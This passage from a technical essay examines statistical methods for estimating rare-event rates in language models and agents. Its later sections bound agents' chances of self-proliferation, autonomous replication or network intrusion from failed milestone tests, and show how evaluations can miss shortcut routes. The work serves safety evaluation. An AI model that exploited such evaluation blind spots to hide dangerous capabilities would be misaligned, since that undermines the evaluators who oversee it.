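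For the coin, $e^D$ is about $3\times10^{12}$. That is not nearly enough, because the logarithms are nowhere near their average: half of the successes have tiny ones and half have huge ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem has a second term for such variation. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the average with an exact condition. Draw a success $Y$ from the original process and divide its weight by $p$. As a series of problems gets harder, $\hat p/p$ converges to 1 if and only if

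$$\frac{w(Y)}{n\,p}\to 0 \quad\text{in probability}.$$

The number of runs, $n$, must be much larger than the relative weight of almost every kind of success that matters under the original process. Half of the coin's successes have a relative weight of at least $2.7\times10^{24}$, so $n$ must be far larger than that.

To check the condition, evaluators would need to know which successes of the original process the proposal misses, but they see only the proposal's successes.

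### Why the observed error looks small

The usual standard error is calculated from the spread of the observed values, so it leaves out contributions from values that have not been sampled. Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate this by sampling the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighting to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their example includes all outcomes rather than selecting a rare event, so the true average weight is exactly 1.

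In 1,000 samples, there is an 82% chance that none has 68 or more heads, although 71% of the target distribution is in that range. When none does, the estimate averages 0.29 and the observed standard error is typically below 0.2, although the true standard deviation of the estimate is 53.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the observed variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance, and this size is the same for every problem. Some problems need far more samples than that, so a small observed variance can't show that the estimate has converged. The theorem establishes this only in principle, because for a tolerance of 0.1 its limit on the sample size is about $10^{303}$.

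Another common check is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of samples if all weights are equal and 1 if a single weight dominates. For 10,000 throws of the coin loaded towards heads, the roughly 5,500 successes have an effective sample size of about 1,800. This looks healthy, and it is a fair description of the heads side. Yang and colleagues warn that unobserved routes can make the true mismatch arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high. They use it to adjust their proposals during training, not to certify the result.

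Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check, which is the largest weight's average share of the sum of all weights. It gives a correct warning in their coin example, but they also construct a case where it fails. Under the proposal, $N$ outcomes are equally likely. The target puts slightly more than half of its probability on one outcome and spreads the rest evenly over the others. That outcome has weight $(N+1)/2$, and all the others have weight 1/2. With a million outcomes and 1,000 samples, there is a 99.9% chance that every observed weight is 1/2. The largest weight is then a thousandth of the total, the effective sample size is 1,000, the observed variance is zero, and the estimate is half the true value.

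### What repetitions and comparisons can detect

Repeating the whole procedure independently reveals a missed route only if at least one repetition finds it. In the example where one evaluation in fifty finds the main route, ten repetitions all miss it 82% of the time, and an evaluator needs 149 repetitions for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. If exactly one of ten finds it, the average of their estimates is 4.6 times the true value, and that one estimate supplies 98% of the total. Discarding it as an outlier would bring the average back to a tenth of the true value.

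Bréhier and colleagues suggest many repetitions with few trajectories each, because the repetitions can run in parallel. When the budget is small, this increases the relative error. For $p=10^{-6}$ in the ideal case, the average of ten repetitions with ten trajectories each has a relative error of 55%, compared with 38% for one run with 100 trajectories. However, the single run gives no independent results to compare.

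Using several scores helps if they favour different routes. In the two-channel simulations, comparison with the distance score revealed the problem with the other two, which could otherwise have appeared to confirm each other. Without the 1,000 largest of six million estimates, those two averaged $4.2\times10^{-10}$ and $4.8\times10^{-10}$, while the distance score gave $1.5\times10^{-9}$. Someone who trusted the majority would have chosen a value about a quarter of the true one. Overlapping confidence intervals are also weak evidence of accuracy, because all the scores may neglect the same route.

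Another test is to make the event common enough to count directly. Bréhier and colleagues compared adaptive splitting with 600 million direct simulations in several easier cases, with probabilities down to $1.6\times10^{-5}$, and the results agreed. Such a comparison is good at catching programming errors and wrong weights, but it can fail to show that a method ignores a route that matters only when the event is rare. Suppose one route has a probability of $10^{-2}$ in the easiest version of a task and becomes 100 times less likely with each increase in difficulty, while another starts at $10^{-4}$ and becomes ten times less likely. In the easiest version, ignoring the second route makes the estimate only 1% too low. After three increases in difficulty, the probabilities are $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, and the estimate is one-eleventh of the true value.

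Reporting quantiles shows what a typical evaluation would find. Yang and colleagues object to the usual summary, the mean squared relative error, because an underestimate can contribute at most 1, while an estimate 100 times too high contributes 9,801. It therefore depends on overestimates that may be too rare to appear in the test. In the one-in-fifty example, the mean squared relative error is about 40, but a series that never finds the main route gives 0.81. They instead report the distance from the true value, in orders of magnitude, that includes 95% of the estimates. Here it is one order of magnitude, which correctly describes the typical error.

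This measure requires a known answer, so it can test a method but not an individual result. When the answer is unknown, an evaluator can report the median and range of the repeated estimates, along with the mean, the largest estimate and the number of zeros. In the example, the middle 90% of estimates would all be near $10^{-7}$, so they would appear to agree very well. The median can't replace the mean as the estimate, because more repetitions would leave it at $10^{-7}$.

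### When a low estimate supports a claim of inability

Being right on average is useful to an insurer that adds up thousands of estimates, because the high ones offset the low ones. It offers much less protection when a single estimate decides whether a developer may release an agent. Suppose the rule treats an agent as unable to do a dangerous task if its estimated success rate is below $2\times10^{-7}$. The agent in the one-in-fifty example has a true success rate five times that threshold, but the rule would wrongly treat it as unable to do the task 98% of the time.

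Parulekar and Liu argue that the measure of error should reflect these costs, since an underestimate can hide a real failure while an overestimate leads to a false alarm or wasted checking. They compare several penalties for estimating $\hat p$ when the truth is $p$. Squared relative error charges 0.81 for an estimate ten times too low and 81 for one ten times too high. The Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1,$$

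charges 6.7 and 1.4, so it treats the underestimate as the worse mistake. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Parulekar and Liu modify it to give zero a large but finite penalty, and add a setting for how much worse underestimates should count. A penalty of this kind can change which method ranks best, but it cannot reveal that a particular estimate is too low.

An unbiased estimate that is never negative gives a lower confidence bound on the true probability $p$, however skewed the method is, but doesn't by itself give an upper bound. By Markov's inequality, such an estimate is at least $20p$ no more than 5% of the time, so dividing it by 20 gives a 95% lower confidence bound. For example, an estimate of $10^{-3}$ is good evidence that the success rate is at least $5\times10^{-5}$.

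No such rule gives an upper bound, because an unbiased method can produce estimates far below the true value in nearly every run. An upper bound requires a limit on the true variance that doesn't come from the sample. The known weights provide this limit for the random walk with swapped step probabilities. Nobody has such a limit for an agent that may have an undiscovered route to its goal, so a low estimate alone can't show that the agent is unable to do the task.

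## Tests on language models whose rare-event rates are known

A low estimate is hard to judge when the true rate is unknown. Language models make such estimates easier to check because they assign an explicit probability to every possible next token. Researchers can pick a rare output, establish its true rate with a separate method that needs more computation, and compare each estimation method's result with that rate. Some of these tests cover rates as low as one in a billion.

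### Establishing a rate of one in a billion

Several of the tests use a setting that Wu and Hilton devised, in which the inputs are random strings and the rare event is that the model's most probable next token is a particular target. They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and Python code. For each combination they ran the model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token was the most probable. They then picked 256 targets with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs per target. In that many runs of direct sampling, a target with a rate of $10^{-5}$ would appear 0.66 times on average, and one with a rate of $10^{-9}$ would appear 0.00007 times.

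The count is precise only for the more common targets. A token with a rate of $10^{-5}$ comes up about 43,000 times in 4.3 billion inputs, but one with a rate of $10^{-9}$ comes up about four times. Parulekar and Liu put the relative error of the reference rate at 48% for a token that rare.

For text that the model samples at random, Yang and colleagues have a much more precise method. Their main event is that a given token $v$ appears somewhere in the next $L$ tokens after a fixed prompt. It can appear for the first time at only one position, and the model states its probability at each position, so

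$$p = E\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P(v\mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf 1\{v \text{ has not yet appeared}\}\right],$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before position $\ell$. Every ordinary run contributes to this average, even if $v$ never appears in any of them. With about a million runs of 50 tokens, the reference rate of the rarest event at that length, $3.97\times10^{-9}$, has a relative error of 0.74%. Counting appearances would take 4.6 trillion runs to do as well.

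The formula replaces the last random draw with its known probability, so it works only for events that one known token completes. No single token completes a harmful answer or the takeover of a network, so Yang and colleagues don't let the methods under test use the formula. They tell those methods only whether the event happened in each run.

### Random inputs and fitted activations

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling draws strings from a distribution that favours inputs likely to produce the target, then reweights the results. It can give a positive estimate only if it finds an input that produces the target. Activation extrapolation avoids this search by using activations, the numbers that a model computes internally on the way to its output. The more elaborate of its two versions runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits the activations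 from each run into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target.

Recombining the parts assumes that they are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are extreme, and each part is extreme for one input in 10,000. Recombination then gives an estimated rate of $10^{-8}$. The true rate is $10^{-4}$ if the two parts are always extreme together and zero if they never are. Checking the correlation would not reveal the error in either case, because these inputs are too few to affect it much.

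Importance sampling did better than recombination in this first comparison, and both beat the best constant guess. But before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known rates, partly because their penalty is undefined for an estimate of zero. This adjustment can make a method whose estimates are always ten times too high look perfect, and an evaluator facing an unknown rate can't make it. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without the adjustment and with a bug in the recombination program corrected. Under a penalty that treats errors in both directions about equally, recombination did better than importance sampling, which often returned zero for the rarest targets. Recombination's estimates were too high, especially for those targets.

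Parulekar and Liu also tested adaptive splitting on the activations themselves. Their program starts with 2,000 sets of activations and scores each by how far the target token leads or trails its strongest competitor. At each level it keeps roughly the best 40%, copies them, and varies the copies with a Markov chain, as in subset simulation. Reaching a rate of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels.

The Markov chain requires a formula for the probability of any set of activations, and nobody has one for the activations that real inputs produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore use an approximation in which each rescaled coordinate independently follows Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails. The chain preserves this fitted distribution, so more samples bring the estimate closer to the event's probability under the fit rather than to its true rate.

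The difference can be large because the event lies far out in the tails, where the data provide little evidence about which curve is right. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 with probability $2.9\times10^{-7}$. For a variable with this t-distribution, the probability is 0.002, about 7,000 times as high. The sampler can also reach activations that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu attribute severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings to the poor fit in the tails. On these strings, splitting had about four times the average penalty of recombination with the two-layer model.

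The ranking of the methods depends on the loss function. Measured by squared error in orders of magnitude, splitting beat recombination on all three models. Recombination did better under the Itakura–Saito loss, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, because its errors are mostly overestimates. Suppose method A is five times too low on half of the events and five times too high on the rest, while method B is always ten times too high. The mean squared errors in orders of magnitude are 0.49 for A and 1 for B, but the Itakura–Saito losses are 1.60 for A and 1.40 for B. B therefore ranks first under the Itakura–Saito loss even though it is off by a larger factor on every event.

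### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request. They sample from a version of the same model, altered internally to make harmful answers more common, and reweight the results. Another language model judges the answers, so they are estimating how often the judge calls an answer harmful. They tested five models on 313 harmful requests, comparing estimates from 1,000 reweighted answers per request with estimates from 10,000 direct ones. The estimates generally agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the direct estimates. About 500 samples were enough for rates near $10^{-4}$.

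The direct estimates are a weak check at such low rates. A rate of $10^{-4}$ produces one harmful answer in 10,000 on average, and observing one is compatible with any rate from $2.5\times10^{-6}$ to $5.6\times10^{-4}$. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 direct answers was harmful. A request with a true rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ has a 26% chance of staying in the comparison. If it stays, its reference rate is at least $10^{-4}$, so a perfect estimate would look more than three times too low.

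Yang and colleagues test much rarer events against much better reference rates. Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly changed weights. In each round of training, the copy generates a batch of texts, and the program adjusts the copy's weights to strengthen a signal related to the event while penalising departures from the original model. For a token event, the signal is the copy's probability for the target token. After training, they freeze the copy and reweight fresh texts from it, so a poor signal makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. If the penalty is too weak, the copy learns to produce the event in only a few ways, and most estimates are far too low.

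The tests cover 319 events on GPT-2 Small and on Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. One measure is the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate. For an event with rate $p$, direct sampling needs about $3/p$ samples, by the rule of three, because an estimate of zero is never within a factor of ten. For ten events with rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, that came to an average of 92 million samples, compared with 1,103 for the trained proposal. Including training, the proposal took 37 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 25 days for direct sampling, a speedup of 949 times. For events this rare, the speedup stayed above 800 times for all three text lengths and every accuracy level plotted. For 60 GPT-2 events with rates between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the 95th-percentile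 error with 128 samples averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15.

The gains were much smaller for events that require three words in a ten-token text:

| Required words | True rate | Direct samples needed | Samples from the trained proposal | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and", in this order | $2.6\times10^{-3}$ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in this order | $1.3\times10^{-6}$ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |
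| "the", "was", "and", in any order | $6.6\times10^{-3}$ | 455 | 256 | 0.007 |
| "the", "was", "connect", in any order | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 |

A gain below 1 means the method did worse than direct sampling. For the common events, direct sampling finishes long before training does. Events that allow any order are harder because the proposal has to cover all six orders. The method also needed about four times as many samples on Gemma-2 as on GPT-2 Small for comparable token events.

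The training signal in these tests is also unusually good. In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained to produce the word "connect" for events that required further words or accepted alternatives. The error grew as the event differed more from the signal. For an agent that might delete important data, they suggest a signal for a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, even though many runs with that command would do no harm.

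### Copying and rewriting texts

In the experiment closest to ordinary splitting, Yang and colleagues used GPT-2 Small to generate many texts in parallel. At intervals, the program copied the unfinished texts that seemed most likely to produce the target token soon, and dropped others. On ten events with rates between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, this method was 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling. The copies came mostly from a few beginnings.

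The events probably contributed to the poor result. The precision of the reference rates shows how much a run's total chance of producing the token varies. For the rarest 50-token event, the standard deviation between runs is about 7.5 times the mean. The standard deviation would be about 16,000 times the mean if the token were rare because a run first had to reach an unusual passage that made it almost certain. Most of the rarity therefore comes from one unlikely draw, as with the lock that reacts only to the complete code, so splitting has few intermediate stages to use. An agent task with real stages could suit splitting much better.

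Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, apply transition path sampling to TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million parameters that writes children's stories. They estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read, according to a standard readability formula, and how often it produces completions to which it gives an extremely high or low probability. Each move lets the model rewrite the text from a random point on. The program doesn't need a successful text to start from, because its target distribution favours high or low scores without excluding any text:

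$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{e^{-\lambda\varphi(x)}\,p(x)}{Z(\lambda)} .$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the score of text $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the direction and strength of the bias. The constant $Z(\lambda)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is unknown. Dorman and colleagues sample at several values of $\lambda$ and solve for all the constants together to recover the rates in the original model. They use a method that chemists developed for combining biased simulations. The estimates converge to the true rates as the chains get longer.

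Yang and colleagues tried this method on five of their token events, with ten-token texts from GPT-2 Small and 1.38 times the computation of their own method. Each target is a word or a fragment of one:

| Target token | True rate | Trained proposal | Transition path sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mere" | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | $6.2\times10^{-4}$ | $6.0\times10^{-4}$ |
| "atten" | $1.1\times10^{-5}$ | $7.5\times10^{-6}$ | $7.4\times10^{-6}$ |
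| "iminary" | $1.8\times10^{-6}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ | 0 |
| "sembly" | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ | $9.4\times10^{-8}$ | 0 |
| "soDeliveryDate" | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | $1.3\times10^{-8}$ | 0 |

Transition path sampling found no instances of events with rates below about $10^{-5}$. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the method's local changes, which make isolated kinds of text hard to reach. The settings may matter as much, because they used the same range of $\lambda$ for every event. This bias made "mere" only 1.7 times as frequent as in the original model and "atten" about six times as frequent. Even a sixfold increase would produce only one or two instances of "iminary" in the 128,000 texts. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with a stronger bias.

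Eshra and colleagues applied subset simulation to prompts built from random numbers. They looked for answers that were far too long or endlessly repetitive in ten open-weight models, and for answers that were far too long in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method needs only the models' answers, and 200 were sometimes enough for an estimate. Some of the estimated rates are high enough to check by direct sampling. For example, the lower of the two estimates for Nemotron-Nano is 0.0093, and 10,000 random prompts would measure a rate of that size with a relative error of about 10%.

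### From fifty tokens to an agent's run

The tests with the most precise reference rates use small models and texts of at most 50 tokens, and nothing outside the model reacts to what it writes. An agent may write many thousands of tokens, and the importance weight of its run is the product of one ratio per token. If these ratios are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the squared relative error of a single weight is $1.01^{50}-1$, or 0.64, after 50 tokens and about $10^{43}$ after 10,000.

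Length alone does not make importance sampling impossible, since the ideal proposal gives every successful run the same weight, $p$, however long the run is. A usable proposal for an agent would have to change the few decisions on which success depends and leave nearly all other tokens alone. Angell and colleagues do something similar. Their altered model writes only the beginning of an answer and the original model writes the rest, so the probability ratio for each later token is 1. Yang and colleagues tested events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$ and needed 349 samples for 10-token texts, 255 for 30-token texts and 1,103 for 50-token texts, but these lengths are too short to predict what happens over a whole agent run.

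Given the same history, the environment responds with the same probabilities whichever model is acting, so those probabilities cancel in the weight. Angell and colleagues give the corresponding formula for conversations with a simulated user, where the product of ratios covers only the model's turns. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know the probabilities of the environment's responses or copy a run halfway through. But altering the model can't make rare conditions in the environment more common, such as a port that is open in one network in a thousand.

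The reasons for failure may also differ. GPT-2 can easily write "connect" but seldom does, whereas an agent that almost never breaks into a network may lack the skill, in which case no modest change to its weights will make success common. Both methods also require access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of closed models usually don't have.

Yang and colleagues' reference formula could be applied to agents when the event is the agent issuing one exact command. At every turn until the agent issues the command, the evaluator would record the probability that the model gives to the whole command, then add up these probabilities for the run. The average of these sums over ordinary runs is the true rate, whatever the environment does between turns. The formula doesn't count equivalent commands, and the estimate is precise only if the event is rare mainly because the agent seldom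 chooses the command, rather than because it seldom reaches a point where the command makes sense. Within those limits, the formula could supply known rates for testing splitting and importance sampling on real agents.

In their review of related work, Yang and colleagues mention adaptive splitting on image classifiers but no test of splitting on complete agent tasks. Højmark and colleagues came close to such a test in their experiment with saved runs, but they hardly tested rare successes.

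## What can be concluded when every milestone test fails

If every run fails at one stage, the splitting estimate is zero, whatever the results at the other stages. As with direct sampling, the evaluator then needs an upper bound on the success rate.

In DeepMind's 2024 tests, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in a self-proliferation task called "Implement paper". From these 40 failures per model, DeepMind calculated a 97.5% Bayesian probability that the model's success rate on a complete trial was below 1 in 2,700.

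This figure depends partly on the method's uniform priors, because the product of several uniformly distributed rates already tends to be small. With no runs at all, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 34% for a task with four milestones and 0.8% for a task with ten. The bound also applies only to a single trial, whereas a deployed agent may try many times. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same 40 failures, without a prior, to bound the risk over a campaign (a series of attempts within a fixed budget).

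### What forty failures rule out

Suppose first that all four milestones have the same success rate $p$. Forty independent runs all fail with probability $(1-p)^{40}$. As in the rule of three, take the largest $p$ for which this probability is still 2.5%, or 1/40:

$$(1-p)^{40}=\frac1{40}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-40^{-1/40}\approx0.088 .$$

If each of four milestones has a success rate of 0.088, a complete trial succeeds with probability $0.088^4$, or about 1 in 16,600.

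The four milestone rates may also differ. One could be as high as 31%, but then the chance of 40 failures would be at least 2.5% only if the other three were zero. Among all combinations of rates for which that chance is at least 2.5%, the product of the four rates is largest when they are equal. So if the true product is above 1 in 16,600, the chance of 40 failures is below 2.5%.

Bounding each milestone separately gives a much looser result. Dividing the permitted error of 2.5% equally among the four milestones gives an upper bound of 40% for each and 2.5% for their product, about 400 times as high as the joint bound. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an engineering example of a system that works only if both of its components do. After six successful tests of one component and eight of the other, combining separate limits gives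 a 90% lower confidence limit of 0.417 for the system's reliability. A joint calculation raises this to 0.681.

### A campaign in which every failure erases all progress

Let the budget be $B$ attempts, where one attempt is one try at one milestone. A trial that fails at the third milestone therefore uses three attempts. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it completes the task only by passing all four milestones in a row. That run of successes can end at attempt 4, 5 or any later attempt up to $B$, which makes $B-3$ possible places. For each place, the probability that the last four attempts pass the four milestones in order is at most $p_1p_2p_3p_4$. Adding up the places gives

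$$P(\text{completion within } B \text{ attempts})\le (B-3)\,p_1p_2p_3p_4 .$$

With the largest product consistent with 40 failures, the right-hand side is 0.9999% for $B=169$ and 1.006% for $B=170$. An evaluator who accepts a 1% risk can therefore permit at most 169 attempts.

This count is slightly too cautious because it treats every attempt as a possible start of the successful run, even attempts at the second milestone, which can't start one. When all rates are 0.088, a run from the beginning to its first failure or completion takes 1.097 attempts on average, which suggests a limit of about $169\times1.097\approx185$.

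Proving that 185 attempts are safe takes more work, because equal rates are no longer the worst case. At $B=185$, equal rates give a risk of 0.995%. Lowering the first rate to 0.083 and raising the others to about 0.090 gives 0.998%, since failing runs then end sooner and leave more attempts for fresh starts. To check that no other combination exceeds 1%, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues had a computer divide all the combinations that 40 failures allow into about 1.28 million small regions. It calculated an upper limit on the risk in each region, rounding every step upwards, and every limit was below 1%. With 186 attempts, equal rates give 1.0009%, so 185 is the maximum.

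An ordinary numerical search for the worst combination would not have been enough, because the search can miss that combination. In an example from Li, reporting the value of a plausible candidate instead of the true optimum turns a 90% confidence limit into one that holds at most 88.7% of the time.

### A campaign in which the agent keeps its progress

If a failure uses up only that attempt and the agent stays at the milestone it had reached, the agent needs four successes anywhere in the budget. With all rates at 0.088, which is the worst case here, the probability of at least four successes is 0.82% in ten attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same 40 failures therefore permit only ten attempts, compared with 185 under full reset. At the same rates, the agent would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time in 169 attempts.

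Two approximations for $k$ milestones with a small common rate $p$ explain the difference:

$$\text{all progress erased: } Bp^k,\qquad\text{all progress kept: } \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}.$$

Both formulas multiply $p^k$ by the number of ways to place $k$ successes among $B$ attempts, which is about $B$ if the successes must be consecutive and about $B^k/k!$ if they can be anywhere. With four milestones, doubling the budget $B$ doubles the risk if the successes must be consecutive and multiplies it by 16 if they can be anywhere. The formula with $B^k/k!$ is accurate only while $Bp$ is also small. For ten attempts it gives 2.5%, three times the exact value.

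If progress is saved halfway, after the second milestone, the successes form two separate pairs, and the same kind of count allows an intermediate number of attempts, 20.

Extra tests also help much less if the agent keeps its progress. For four milestones and a risk limit of 1%, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate these budgets:

| Failed tests per milestone | Attempts permitted, progress erased (analytic bound) | Attempts permitted, progress kept |
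|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of failed tests roughly halves the highest milestone success rate consistent with the results. The agent can then make roughly twice as many attempts at the same risk if it keeps its progress between attempts, or up to about 15 times as many if its progress is erased. Limiting the risk of success over a million attempts to 0.01% would take about 1,200 failed tests in total if progress is erased and 16 million if it is kept.

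An agent that retries within one long run usually keeps its files and notes, and a stolen password may keep working after a later step fails. Unless the evaluator knows that failures erase such progress, the smaller budget is safer to use.

### No other route and no favourable history

All these budgets assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal another way. Suppose a shortcut works once in 1,000 attempts. Over 169 attempts, it alone gives the agent a 16% chance of at least one success, and 40 tests of the planned milestones would most likely not reveal it. In the ten-task comparison by Højmark and colleagues, many successful runs did not pass the milestones in order. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a longer account of the same project, describes a subtask with 12 possible answers, which an agent could guess correctly one time in 12 even after failing the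 earlier milestones. It concludes that none of the methods it examined, apart from complete runs, can reliably bound the success rate on realistic tasks.

The budgets also assume that an agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds the rate in the tests, whatever has happened before. Unbiased splitting only has to get the average over arrivals right, which is 11% in the earlier example of clean and messy work. In that example, the campaign bound requires the rate from the prepared state to be at least 20%, the agent's rate from clean work.

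An average success rate isn't enough to bound a campaign's chance of success, as the earlier example of a hidden cause shows. If the cause is favourable in 8.8% of campaigns, the agent completes the task in 8.8% of them and needs only four attempts. If every attempt instead succeeded independently with probability 0.088, a complete trial would succeed once in 16,600.

The milestone tests can't distinguish these two agents. Each test starts afresh from a prepared state, so it succeeds with probability 0.088 for both agents, independently of the other tests. Every set of results, including forty failures, is therefore equally likely for both, however many tests the evaluator runs. Complete runs could reveal the difference, and so could restarts from states the agent reached by passing a milestone itself, but there are no such states when every test has failed.

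Learning can also violate the assumption. An agent that reads an error message after a failed attempt may do better on its next attempt, but a test that starts from a freshly prepared state leaves out what the agent learned from earlier failures.

### A bound that allows any dependence

Engineers who test safety software face the same problem with success and failure swapped. A system with several backups fails only if all its components fail, just as an agent completes the task only if it passes every milestone. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) bounds the failure probability of such systems from component tests in which nothing failed. The bound doesn't assume that components fail independently, because different programs written for the same purpose tend to fail on similar inputs.

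Applied to milestones, their reasoning is short. The probability of passing all four milestones can't exceed the lowest of the four success rates. Forty failures allow all four rates, and therefore the lowest, to be as high as 0.088. If one cause makes all four successes happen together, a complete trial also succeeds with probability 0.088. The general bound for $N$ failed tests at confidence level $1-\alpha$ is

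$$P(\text{all milestones passed})\le 1-\alpha^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N},$$

which is exactly the bound from $N$ failed complete runs. It doesn't matter how the evaluator divides the tests among the milestones. Running all 40 at the first milestone would give the same result.

Testing milestones separately loses its advantage when their success rates cannot be multiplied. To show with 97.5% confidence that a trial's chance of success is below one in a million, an evaluator needs 116 failed tests, 29 per milestone, if nothing earlier in the trial raises the chance of passing a milestone above its tested rate. If the milestones may depend on each other in any way, the evaluator needs 3.7 million failed tests.

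For tasks with several known routes, Bishop and Povyakalo's general formula replaces $N$ with the smallest number of tests along any one route, so the least-tested route determines the bound. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) shows how to divide a fixed number of tests when the routes overlap. In its five-component example, the best plan gives 40% of the tests to a component whose failure alone brings down the system and none to another component. The formula can't cover a route that nobody has listed, because that route has no tests.

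UK AISI uses a more cautious version of this reasoning in RepliBench, a set of component tasks for autonomous replication. It argues that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate autonomously, given AISI's account of what replication involves. Consistent failure at one task is enough if there is no way around that task, so the argument doesn't require multiplying success rates or knowing how the tasks depend on each other.

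Test records with no successes are also becoming less common. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The rule that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply to DeepMind's 40 failures gives a bound only when there are no successes. Li's approach can handle a mix of successes and failures if the evaluator decides before the tests how to rank every possible set of results as evidence.
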